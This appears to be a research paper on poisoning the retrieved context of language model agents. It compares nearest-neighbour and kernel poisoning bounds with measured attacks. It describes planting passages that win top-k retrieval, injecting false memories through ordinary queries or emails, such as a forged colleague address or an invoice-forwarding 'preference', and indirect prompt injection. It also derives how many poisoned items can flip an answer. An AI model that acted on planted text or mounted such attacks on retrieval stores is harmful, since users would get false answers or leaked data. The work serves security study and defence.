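# Poisoning retrieved context in language model agents: nearest-neighbour and kernel bounds compared with measured attacks

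## How outside text reaches an agent's decision, and how an attacker can change it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, chooses an action, such as searching a document store, opening a web page or sending an email, and calls software tools to carry it out. Much of this text comes from people who are neither the agent's developer nor its user. Poisoning an agent's context means planting text where the agent will later read it, in order to change an answer or an action without altering the model's weights.

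Researchers have worked out how much damage planted data can do to some much simpler methods, which answer a new question by looking up similar old ones. The voting model is the hypothesis that a language model uses retrieved text in roughly the same way, treating each item as a vote for an output, weighted by similarity. If this hypothesis is right, the earlier results should carry over and predict how many planted texts an attacker needs, where those texts must lie, and when the attack must fail.

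### One question through a RAG system

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the method, and companies now sell it as a service.

A retrieval system prepares its text before anyone asks a question. The service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide cuts each uploaded file into chunks of at most 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and consecutive chunks overlap by 400 tokens. An encoder then turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector that represents the text, so that similar texts have nearby vectors. These vectors can be short. Fasolino (2026) built a small but complete system for *In RAG We Trust?* on a machine with 8 GB of memory, and it represents each passage with 384 numbers.

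Suppose a user now asks, "When did we go to the moon?" The system embeds the question too, with the same encoder or with a second one trained alongside it, and compares the result with every stored vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q and e_d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI's guide scores three candidate texts against this question. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a moon cake scores 28%. Counting shared words would reverse the order, with the moon cake sentence first at 40% and the correct sentence last at 0%.

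Top-k retrieval keeps the k stored items whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Fasolino sets k to 3. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 chunks by default and can return up to 50. Developers can also make the service rewrite the query, drop chunks below a score threshold, or mix in keyword matching, and each setting changes which chunks it returns.

The system then assembles a prompt from an instruction, the selected passages and the question. Fasolino's instruction forbids the model to draw on anything except the passages in the prompt, and gives it a stock reply, "Not enough information", for questions that they do not settle. The model produces its answer by in-context inference, meaning that it uses what is in the prompt with no change to its weights. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, compress the whole procedure into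 one line:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

The retriever R picks passages from the store D for the question q, and the generator F turns the question, the passages and the instruction P into the answer y. The store affects the answer only through R, so a planted text that misses the top k has no effect on that answer, whatever it contains. A large store offers limited protection, because five planted texts among a million can still fill every slot in a prompt that holds five. An attack's effect depends on local contamination (the poisoned share of the items near the query) and the dose (the number of poisoned passages that end up in the prompt).

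### Tool results and stored memory

An agent also reads what its tools return. In Anthropic's interface, the model emits a structured request, and the developer's application runs the corresponding code and sends the result back as text. For web search and page fetching, Anthropic's own servers run the code. Retrieval can itself be a tool, as in OpenAI's *File search*, which lets the model query a document store by meaning and by keyword. But when an agent opens a particular web page or email, the text has not been selected from similar ones by comparing embeddings, and there may be no other documents to outweigh it.

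Stored memory carries text from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Before session t, the system takes the user's request x_t and retrieves context c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t) from the memory left by the previous session. After the session, it writes M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the full record of the session, including tool results. The retrieval operator ρ may be plain top-k search or something more elaborate, and the write operator U may extract facts, merge entries or link them. U can save a sentence from an email, and ρ can retrieve it in a later session. The paper's example is an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the false preference and apply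 it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

Nobody has to order the agent to save anything. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, find four channels through which agents write long-term memory:

- an explicit instruction to store something;
- a standing policy in the system prompt, often as vague as saving whatever seems important;
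- automatic summarising when the context fills up or the session ends;
- turning a finished task into a reusable procedure.

In the last three, the model itself decides what to store, and typically nothing checks the entry before it is saved. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how memory lets an attacker spread an attack over several prompts instead of having to succeed within one.

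Agent memory designs differ in how closely they resemble a nearest-neighbour method. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that store each past query with the reasoning that followed it, retrieve the k records whose queries are most similar to the new one, and place them in the prompt as worked examples. This memory is very nearly the table of labelled examples that a nearest-neighbour method uses. Anthropic's *Memory tool* keeps memory as a directory of files that the model reads on demand, so there may be no embedding distance to which nearest-neighbour theory could apply.

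### Neighbour votes and kernel averages

The k-nearest neighbours rule (k-NN) predicts the commonest label among the k stored examples closest to the query. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, describe it as an election in which each neighbour casts one vote for its own label. Kernel regression, also known as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, uses an average in place of the election. It weights each stored label by its example's similarity to the query:

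f(q) = Σ K(q, x_i) y_i / Σ K(q, x_i)

Here x_i is a stored example, y_i is its label, and K is a function that decreases with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight falls as d grows.

In a small example, someone asks whether an office is open on a public holiday, and the store holds five notes at various distances d from the question. Setting 2σ² = 1 makes each note's kernel weight e^(−d²).

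| Note | Distance d | Label | Weight e^(−d²) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | open | 0.779 | 52% |
| B | 1.0 | closed | 0.368 | 24% |
| C | 1.2 | closed | 0.237 | 16% |
| D | 1.5 | open | 0.105 | 7% |
| E | 2.0 | closed | 0.018 | 1% |

With k = 1 the prediction is "open", because note A is nearest. With k = 3 it is "closed", by two votes to one, and with k = 5 it is also "closed", by three to two. Kernel regression, with "open" coded as 1 and "closed" as 0, gives (0.779 + 0.105) / 1.507 ≈ 0.59, which rounds to "open". It uses the same five notes as the k = 5 vote but gives the opposite answer, because note A has more weight than the other four combined. As the bandwidth σ shrinks, the nearest note's share of the weight approaches 100%, and as σ grows, the estimate approaches the plain average, here 0.4.

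An attacker now adds one note labelled "open" at distance 0.6. Under k-NN with k = 5, it replaces note E among the five nearest notes, so a three-to-two vote for "closed" becomes three to two for "open". One planted note was enough to overturn a margin of 1, where the margin is the number of votes for the leading answer minus the number for the runner-up.

Top-k retrieval in a RAG system is a nearest-neighbour search, which is exactly the first half of k-NN. The voting model concerns the second half, where k-NN counts the neighbours' labels and a RAG system uses a language model instead. Retrieved passages have no labels, so the voting model treats the answer a passage supports as its label. A passage that supports no answer, such as the moon cake passage, casts no useful vote.

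### Four attackers

The simplest attack adds items to a store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants the model to answer a target question with a particular false answer. The attacker can insert a few texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages or by hosting websites that the store's owner collects, but cannot read the store or query the model, and may or may not know which encoder the retriever uses. Each planted text must rank in the top k for the target question and, once retrieved, lead the model to the false answer.

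Fasolino's attacker edits passages after retrieval. A compromised cache between the retriever and the prompt would allow this, as would a rendering step that rewrites text. This attacker cannot affect which passages the retriever selects, so an experimenter can vary the number of corrupted passages while keeping the retrieved list fixed, and observe how the model handles bad evidence without considering how it got in.

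An attacker can also write to an agent's memory through ordinary use. Dong and colleagues describe an attacker who is a regular user, able to submit queries and read the replies but not to directly change the memory bank or anyone else's queries. The attack requires only that all users share a memory bank. In their medical example, the attacker wants the agent to answer a question about one patient's prescription with another patient's record. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe an attacker who does not even need a user account. This attacker emails an office worker whose assistant monitors the inbox and saves what it processes to memory. One message claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant recalls the new address when the worker later asks it to write to that colleague.

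The remaining attacker plants instructions in content that the agent opens, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this attack against applications built on language models. Yang and colleagues limit the attacker to appending text once, to a single tool result. Planted text can also end up in the agent's memory, so an email can plant either an instruction or a false memory. It is therefore more useful to distinguish attacks by whether the agent must believe the text, as with a message that misstates a colleague's address, or obey it, as with a message that orders the agent to forward invoices.

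### The argument in four premises

The case for applying neighbour theory to all of this rests on four premises.

1. The model weights retrieved items by their similarity to the query.
2. An attacker can place items near a chosen query.
3. Each item has limited influence on the output.
4. The model treats items as evidence and not as commands.

If all four hold, poisoning bounds for neighbour methods should predict attack results. Such a bound gives a number of poisoned items that cannot change the answer, whichever ones the attacker chooses. If an attack succeeds within that number, at least one premise about the model is false. A failed attack with more items is less informative, because the attacker may only have fallen short of the worst case.

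Similarity weighting is somewhat plausible at first because attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier text, has the same form as kernel regression. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the Nadaraya-Watson formula with any strictly positive kernel is softmax attention with the logarithm of the kernel as its score. The chapter also warns that attention weights show which inputs a layer attends to, not what it passes on, so the evidence has to come from changes in the output. The similarity premise would be in doubt if answers depended on a passage's position in the prompt or how authoritative it sounded, but not on its similarity to the question. It would also be in doubt if the model ignored the passages and answered from its training, in effect adding many votes that no retriever counted. A less serious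 problem would arise if the model used a learned similarity that disagreed with the retriever's, because distances in the store would then be a poor guide to influence in the prompt.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that retrievers optimise for relevance and not for trustworthiness, so attackers can probably get planted text near a query. Evidence that planted texts rarely reach the top k would count against this premise. Perhaps the attacker cannot guess how users will word their questions, or keyword matching and score thresholds exclude the texts. Zou and colleagues note a tension between matching a question and answering it, since the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. If the premise were false, whoever runs the system would benefit, and the theory would still stand because the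 bounds would hold at a dose of zero.

Jia and colleagues show that each poisoned example in k-NN corrupts at most one vote, so its influence is limited by construction. The toy case suggests why a language model might behave differently, since a single note held 52% of the weight under the kernel. The clearest evidence against limited influence would be one planted passage that regularly overturns several honest ones of similar relevance. Yang and colleagues describe how an agent with memory can also act on a poisoned entry and then write the outcome back as a new one. One insertion can then become several entries that each get a vote, and the number of planted items no longer measures the size of the attack.

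The premise that models treat items as evidence has the least support from the way the systems work. Tran and colleagues separate planted documents that act as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions, but the model receives both in the same form. According to Dash and colleagues, a language model processes its whole input as one flat sequence of tokens, with no structural mark between instructions and data. Anthropic recognises the risk and, in its *Browser use tool* documentation, classifies everything a web page supplies as untrusted input. The premise would be weakened if rewording a planted claim as an order raised its success while its similarity and number of copies stayed the same, or if an order worked however many honest passages surrounded it. The premise fails by design in procedural memory, where, as Dash and colleagues describe, an agent stores sequences of steps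 and later loads them to follow. A retrieved item there is a set of instructions even when nobody has tampered with it.

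## Does a language model predict by weighing similar examples?

The premise that a model weights items by their similarity to the query starts from two formulas with the same shape. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. For the token it is processing, a head computes a query vector q, and for every token so far it computes a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. Its output is an average of the values. With d as the number of entries in a key, the formulas are:

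Kernel regression: f(q) = Σ K(q, x_i) y_i / Σ K(q, x_i)

Softmax attention: h(q) = Σ exp(q·k_i/√d) v_i / Σ exp(q·k_i/√d)

| Kernel regression | Softmax attention |
|---|---|
| Query q | Query vector of the token from which the model predicts the answer |
| Position x_i of a stored example | Key k_i |
| Label y_i | Value v_i |
| Kernel K(q, x_i) | exp(q·k_i/√d) |
| Sum of kernel weights | Softmax denominator |

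*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) shows that the attention kernel is a Gaussian kernel, up to a constant factor, if all queries and keys have length 1. In that case ‖q − k‖² = 2 − 2q·k, and the constant factor cancels when the weights are normalised. Real keys vary in length, and of two keys at the same distance from the query, the longer one gets more weight. Attention also computes queries and keys with separate matrices, so the same text has one vector as a query and another as a key. The weights then have no simple interpretation as distances in a single space.

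Training also sets the bandwidth. If the vectors had length 1 and d = 64, the weights could only range from 0.88 to 1.13, which is close to a plain average. Training makes a head selective by giving it longer vectors.

The formulas match in every attention head of every transformer, whatever the model is doing, so the match can't show that a model reaches its answers by weighing examples.

### From Bayesian inference to a kernel average

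*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect that a language model predicts by weighing similar examples. It treats training text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves step by step between unseen states and emits a token at random from each. Every task, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, has its own starting state. A prompt consists of n labelled examples drawn independently from one task, with a delimiter after each, followed by a new input.

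Two assumptions come from an earlier theory, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). The delimiter must reliably mark the start of a new sequence, and any two tasks must produce text different enough for the examples to tell them apart. Given these, Han and colleagues compare a kernel average of the labels with the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reader of the prompt would assign. With high probability, the two differ by at most

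η²ε_θ + (a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n)

The proof first assumes that the task is known. The kernel compares two texts by how each shifts the probabilities of the hidden states, rescaled by the covariance of those shifts. With the task's own covariance, the kernel average gives the right label probabilities in expectation, and the random error shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem's kernel instead uses the covariance of the whole training text, which adds an error of up to η²ε_θ, where ε_θ measures the difference between the two covariances and η bounds the size of a shift. The last step shows that uncertainty about the task shrinks exponentially as n grows.

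The term η²ε_θ does not depend on n, so for a task that looks unlike the training text, the gap may remain however many examples the prompt contains.

The theorem applies to an ideal predictor. Han and colleagues connect it to transformers through what they call a "loose analogy", in which attention's exponential replaces their plain dot product. The dot product can be negative, so an example could count against its own label, which cannot happen in an ordinary vote. For poisoning, the most important assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the true task. An attacker's examples are not, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model keeps averaging once some of the examples are planted.

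### Looking for the average inside the model

Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J 6B, an open model with 28 layers of 16 attention heads, using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each head, they took the highest attention weight on any part of each example, used those weights to average the examples' labels, and compared the winning label with the model's output. The best head, in layer 17, matched the output 89.2% of the time, and the heads that did well were in layers 16 to 21.

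That figure overstates the evidence for a shared mechanism. The model was right on 89.6% of inputs and the head's average on 86.4%, so with two labels they would agree about 79% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Only the remaining ten points are evidence for a shared mechanism. Han and colleagues also picked the head after seeing the results for all 448 heads. When they used one head for six tasks, it matched the model's output on 82% of SST-2 inputs and on 62% to 74% of inputs for the other five tasks.

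In one of their comparisons, which bears directly on retrieval, kernel regression labelled 78.9% of SST-2 sentences correctly when it used the best head's features. When an off-the-shelf sentence encoder supplied the similarities, accuracy fell to 50.3%, which is chance level. An encoder can place two reviews close together because both discuss the acting, while a head useful for classifying sentiment has to group reviews by sentiment.

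A head can also match the model's output without contributing to it. To rule this out, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, copied internal activity from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another that differed in a single respect, and measured how much the answer changed. They tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts containing up to twelve labelled sentences. The labels were arbitrary, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints.

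In each label token, the value holds the label's identity and the key holds the class of the sentence before it. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, values in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect in Qwen3-4B. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the answer moved by 2.87 nats (a change of 2 nats is a factor of about seven in relative probability), and keys in the same layers carried 2.35 nats of that change. About ninety heads in the upper layers match the class of the new sentence against the stored keys and copy out the labels. None of these heads directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so the search for a single head that does the kernel regression, as in the GPT-J test, was probably misdirected.

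This is the strongest support so far for the voting model, since it shows that a lookup by key causes much of the answer. It also shows a stranger kernel than a Gaussian:

- Replacing a sentence with another of the same class moved the answer by only 0.08 nats. A complaint about soup and a complaint about a hotel count about the same, so an attacker might gain nothing by moving a planted example closer to the query once it is in the right class.
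- Each head spends a roughly fixed amount of attention on the matching examples, and additional ones divide it. A planted example would then take weight from the honest examples of its class, and the poisoned share of that class would matter more than the number planted.
- The heads copy labels only if some label has already appeared twice. Otherwise their attention goes to the start of the prompt and neither label gains. A nearest-neighbour rule has no such condition.

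Gao and Gao estimate that 60% of the effect of changing the query's class passes through these heads. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar search-and-copy process and other mechanisms that solve the same tasks in parallel. Both studies concern short labelled examples.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared models' answers without examining their internals. For each test sentence, they retrieved the k most similar training examples and gave them to three language models, k-NN, and logistic regression (a simple classifier fitted by gradient descent). At k = 20, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with k-NN, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 on one set of news topics, 0.46 on SST-2 and −0.02 on a task of spotting machine-written text. Agreement was higher on datasets where the retrieved examples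 were more relevant (a correlation of 0.69 over only six datasets), and slightly higher with k-NN than with logistic regression.

On SST-2, k-NN was right 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%. A modern model hardly needs examples to recognise a favourable review, and when it can already do a task, its predictions don't depend only on the retrieved examples.

### What attention can learn to do

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied what attention learns when a task rewards it for weighing neighbours. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* proves that gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error, can make a single attention layer converge to k-NN with k = 1. The examples are points spread evenly over a sphere, with labels of +1 or −1 that are unrelated to position. The layer's values are fixed, and training moves its output towards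 the label of the example nearest to the query.

The error surface is complicated, and gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to reach its minimum. From a specially chosen starting point, however, the whole training run can be described by how two numbers change. One keeps the query from attending to its own blank label. The other multiplies the similarity between query and example, so it acts as an inverse bandwidth. As the error falls to zero, the attention weight concentrates on the nearest example. A second theorem covers new points on the sphere with any bounded labels. The trained layer still acts like a nearest-neighbour rule there, provided that examples whose labels differ from the nearest example's are clearly further away.

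This layer was trained to give nearest-neighbour answers, whereas language models are trained to predict text. The proof shows that attention can learn the nearest-neighbour rule through ordinary training, but not whether GPT-J did.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, constructed a transformer that computes Gaussian kernel regression exactly. They also trained transformers to predict the values of unfamiliar functions from n examples, and found that attention in the last layer closely followed a Gaussian kernel. One part of their error bound falls as training covers more functions, and the other falls as the prompt gets longer, roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+D)), where α measures how smooth the function is and D is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. With α = 1, halving the second part takes 4 times as many examples if D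 = 2, and 64 times as many if D = 10. Near neighbours are scarce in many dimensions, which presumably leaves an attacker plenty of room to place an item closer to a query than any honest one.

In a follow-up, *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) let the kernel itself adapt. They trained transformers on tasks that all depended on the same few directions in the data, and attention came to measure distance only along those directions. This would explain how a model could treat two complaints about different things as neighbours. Miftachov and colleagues built the kernel into a model for tabular data by replacing its last stage with an explicit weighted average of training labels. Its accuracy on 55 datasets stayed level with that of existing models, so restricting a model to a kernel average seems to reduce accuracy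 little, at least for tables.

### Gradient descent, ridge regression and Bayesian updating

An alternative to the kernel account is that a transformer fits a small model to the examples as it reads them. Suppose the small model predicts y as w·x and starts from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size c, gives w = c Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for a query q is c Σ y_i (x_i·q). This is still a sum of labels weighted by similarity, with a dot product as the kernel and no denominator. The second step differs because it uses only the part of each label that the first step failed to predict, so examples that repeat what the model has already fitted have little further effect.

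Ridge regression is where this process ends up if a penalty keeps w small. In its kernel form the prediction is

f(q) = k_qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where k_q lists the similarities between the query and the examples, K holds the examples' similarities to one another, y lists the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty. The inverse matrix discounts examples that resemble each other. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove that with squared loss, a linear output and fixed features, adapting a model's parameters to its context is equivalent to this formula.

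There is good evidence for these accounts when the task is to predict numbers. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reviews experiments in which transformers trained on random linear regression problems appear to learn gradient methods. Models trained on ordinary text do something comparable. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs from randomly generated functions. The models' errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest example, so the models were not just doing that. Their errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, whose central prediction is the ridge formula above. The study did not compare the models with a smooth kernel average, which would also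 beat copying in many cases.

Kernel voting and ridge regression give different predictions when an attacker plants copies of a passage. Say one clean passage, coded +1, has similarity 0.8 to the query, and an attacker plants m identical passages, coded −1, with similarity 0.3. The clean and planted passages have similarity 0 to each other. Under a kernel vote the sum is 0.8 − 0.3m, which turns negative at m = 3. Under ridge regression with λ = 1, the clean passage contributes 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 and the planted ones together subtract 0.3 × m/(m + 1), which is always less than 0.3, so the prediction stays positive however many copies the attacker plants.

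They also differ in how distance affects an example's weight. When least squares (ridge regression without the penalty) fits a straight line through zero, it weights each example in proportion to x_i. For a query at x = 1, an example at x = 10 counts ten times as much as an example at x = 1, because it gives more information about the slope. If a language model predicted this way, a poisoned item would not need to be near the query to change the prediction, and local contamination would be the wrong thing to measure.

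On the Bayesian account, the model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept that it learned in training. The best evidence for this account against a pure vote is that text without a label can help. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* describes an experiment in which GPT-3 completed passages after seeing five short or five long examples. The extra text in the long examples had no direct bearing on the mapping from input to output, but it raised accuracy by just under one point, about 56% of the gain from using ten short examples instead of five. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise found that similar examples in the prompt made no difference to whether a model recognised the task.

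In Bayesian updating, each passage multiplies the odds of an answer, whereas in a vote each passage adds to the answer's total. Suppose training has left a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a false answer, and each independent passage that asserts the answer multiplies its odds by 10. Three passages bring the odds to even, and a fourth makes the false answer ten times as likely as the true one. The poisoned passages must first offset what the model learned in training, and then one more can change the answer. In a vote among retrieved passages, the number of poisoned passages needed depends on the honest passages retrieved with them.

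Han and colleagues' theorem implies that the Bayesian and kernel accounts give increasingly similar predictions as the number of examples grows. RAG prompts often contain only three to ten passages, so the two accounts could easily differ there.

None of the rival explanations fits real models cleanly. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) notes that many studies supporting the gradient-descent account use synthetic settings. Solving such problems doesn't prove that a model uses gradient descent, since *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that kernel regression with fixed features can also solve in-context linear regression. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether language models behave like Bayesian learners. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's expected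 prediction should not change after it generates more data from its own predictions and reads it back. Language models passed this test on short runs, but their predictions drifted on longer ones.

### Order, and examples that teach a method

Shuffling the examples changes a language model's predictions, but it wouldn't change those of kernel regression, which sums over the examples. Han and colleagues list this sensitivity to order, along with models' tolerance of random labels, among the facts that their kernel regression account doesn't explain. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) uses it as evidence against the idea that models learn in context by gradient descent, which also ignores order when it computes each step from all the examples at once. In LLaMA-7B, ten orderings of the same eight examples produced different output probabilities.

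*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined ten sets of examples with ten orderings, using models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when the same examples were reordered and 2.25 when different examples were chosen. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered more than choice. Two points is a small difference, though *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites swings of about 15% in work from 2022. A theory that predicts answers from the choice of examples alone still omits an effect about as large as the one it includes.

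Order matters less when there are many examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. They also restricted attention so that examples were mostly processed in small local groups and only the test input could draw on all of them, and performance barely fell. These results fit the voting model, in which each item has its own position and label regardless of the items around it. The model fits much less well with the effect of sorting 1,169 examples by label, which lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels.

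A weaker form of the kernel account could still hold. In these models, a token's key and value depend on all the earlier text it can attend to. The first example has nothing before it and the last has all the others, so reordering the examples gives each one a slightly different key and value. The final step could still be a kernel average over keys and values that change with the order. Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that counteract the most recent label. Disabling them left the model biased towards whatever label came last, so in these models recency is a separate influence that the network has learned to offset.

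The kernel account fails more seriously when the examples contain worked reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave five models either the examples most similar to each question or the least similar. On BANKING77, a set of customer queries to classify, the similar examples worked better, as a kernel account predicts. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the similar examples worked consistently worse than the dissimilar ones or an unselected set. Two geometry problems can use the same words but need different methods. Adding more reasoning examples also made the results more sensitive to the order of the examples, the reverse of what happens in classification.

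*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) also found a difference between tasks when it removed the most similar tenth of the examples. Classification performance fell, while most other tasks did about as well as when the least similar tenth was removed. Some agents retrieve past queries together with the reasoning that followed. If the new task requires a method more than a label, an agent may use those records very differently from votes.

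### The retriever's cut-off and the model's weights

A RAG system involves two notions of similarity, and only one of them is in dispute. Top-k retrieval, by the retriever's score s, is a neighbour search by construction, and a passage in place k + 1 has a weight of exactly zero, however close it came. The voting model adds a claim about what happens to the rest:

f(q) = Σ K(q, i) y_i / Σ K(q, i), summed over the k passages with the highest s

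The kernel K belongs to the language model, and nobody designs it to agree with the retrieval score s. A high s gets a planted passage into the prompt, but the passage's influence there depends on K. The encoder that scored at chance on SST-2 and Gao and Gao's class-based keys both suggest that raising s further may not increase that influence.

If K is nearly flat over the retrieved passages, the formula becomes a majority vote, and the attacker needs enough passages to outnumber the unpoisoned ones. If K is steep, one well-placed passage can be enough. Narnoli and Surdeanu report that weighting k-NN's votes by similarity hardly changed its results, perhaps because the top k passages are all about equally close to the query. But those weights came from the retriever's encoder, so the result shows that s is fairly flat among the top k and doesn't establish the shape of K.

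### What a passage votes for

In k-NN, each stored example has one fixed label y_i. The voting model uses the answer a passage supports as that passage's label, but this answer depends on the question. For example, a sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 supports "July 1969" if the question is when people first landed on the moon, "the first lunar landing" if the question is what happened in July 1969, and no answer if the question is who went.

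Votes for prose answers are also hard to count. One passage may give a date as "1969" and another as "the summer before Woodstock", and whether these count as the same answer depends on the model. A passage can also mention an answer only to deny it, or present two answers with different confidence. An attacker who writes a passage controls its wording as well as its position and answer, and emphatic wording might add more weight than similarity does. Gao and Gao place long-form tasks outside the scope of their circuit, so nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism produces paragraph-length answers.

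One workable definition of a passage's label is the answer the language model gives to the question when shown only that passage. If the voting model is right, then when the language model sees all the passages together, it should give the single-passage answer with the most weight behind it.

This test can fail even without an attacker. Suppose one passage names the architect of a building and another gives the town where that architect was born. If a user asks where the building's architect was born, the model may be unable to answer from either passage alone but give the right town when it has both. No weighting of the single-passage answers produces that town, because neither answer contains it.

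## How many poisoned neighbours change a majority vote

In the simplest form of the voting model, each retrieved passage supports one answer or none, and all votes count equally. The vote counts alone then determine how many passages can be poisoned without changing the answer. Jia and colleagues proved this for k-NN and for radius nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among all stored examples within a fixed distance r of the query. Plain top-k retrieval corresponds to k-NN. A RAG system that kept every passage above a score threshold, however many there were, would correspond to the radius rule.

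### The certificate

Let a be the leading answer, with s_a votes, and b the runner-up, with s_b. An attacker may add, delete or alter up to e stored items. Each such change affects at most one place among the neighbours, so a loses at most e votes and b gains at most e. The margin after the attack is at least

(s_a − e) − (s_b + e) = s_a − s_b − 2e

The prediction stays the same while this number is above zero, or at zero if the tie-breaking rule favours a. The largest e that meets the condition is

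e* = ⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the tie term t is 1 if ties go to a and 0 if they go to b. This is a certificate, a proof that the output cannot change when no more than a given number of items are poisoned. It covers every other answer too, because none of them starts with more votes than b.

The proof requires that the attacker's items not change the ranking of the honest ones. Jia and colleagues therefore break ties in distance by a fixed order, such as a cryptographic hash of each example, rather than at random. An encoder trained on the store's own text would violate this requirement, because planted text could change the embeddings of everything else.

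The certificate is exact for an attacker who can replace items. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that, if ties go the attacker's way, the smallest number of replacements that can change a k-NN prediction is half the margin, rounded up. This is one more than the certificate allows.

With k = 5 and the tie term ignored, a 5–0 vote tolerates two poisoned items, because two replacements make it 3–2 and a third makes it 2–3. A 4–1 vote tolerates one. If only two of the five passages give the same answer and the other three give none, the margin is 2 but the tolerance is zero, because altering one of the two leaves a 1–1 tie.

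| k | For the leader | For the runner-up | Silent | Margin | Poisoned items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling k from five to ten raises the number of poisoned passages a unanimous vote can tolerate from two to four, but the tolerance stays at two if the five extra passages are irrelevant.

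### Attackers who can only insert

Most attackers on a document store can add passages but cannot edit or delete other people's. An inserted item that lands among the k nearest neighbours adds a vote for b and pushes out the farthest of the previous k. The margin falls by two if that neighbour voted for a, falls by one if it voted for neither a nor b, and doesn't change if it voted for b.

Under a fixed radius, an inserted item doesn't displace an existing neighbour, so each insertion lowers the margin by one. A 5–0 vote survives four insertions, whereas under k-NN it is guaranteed to survive only two. Jia and colleagues' theorem gives both rules the same number because it also allows the attacker to alter items, and changing a vote for a into a vote for b lowers the margin by two under either rule.

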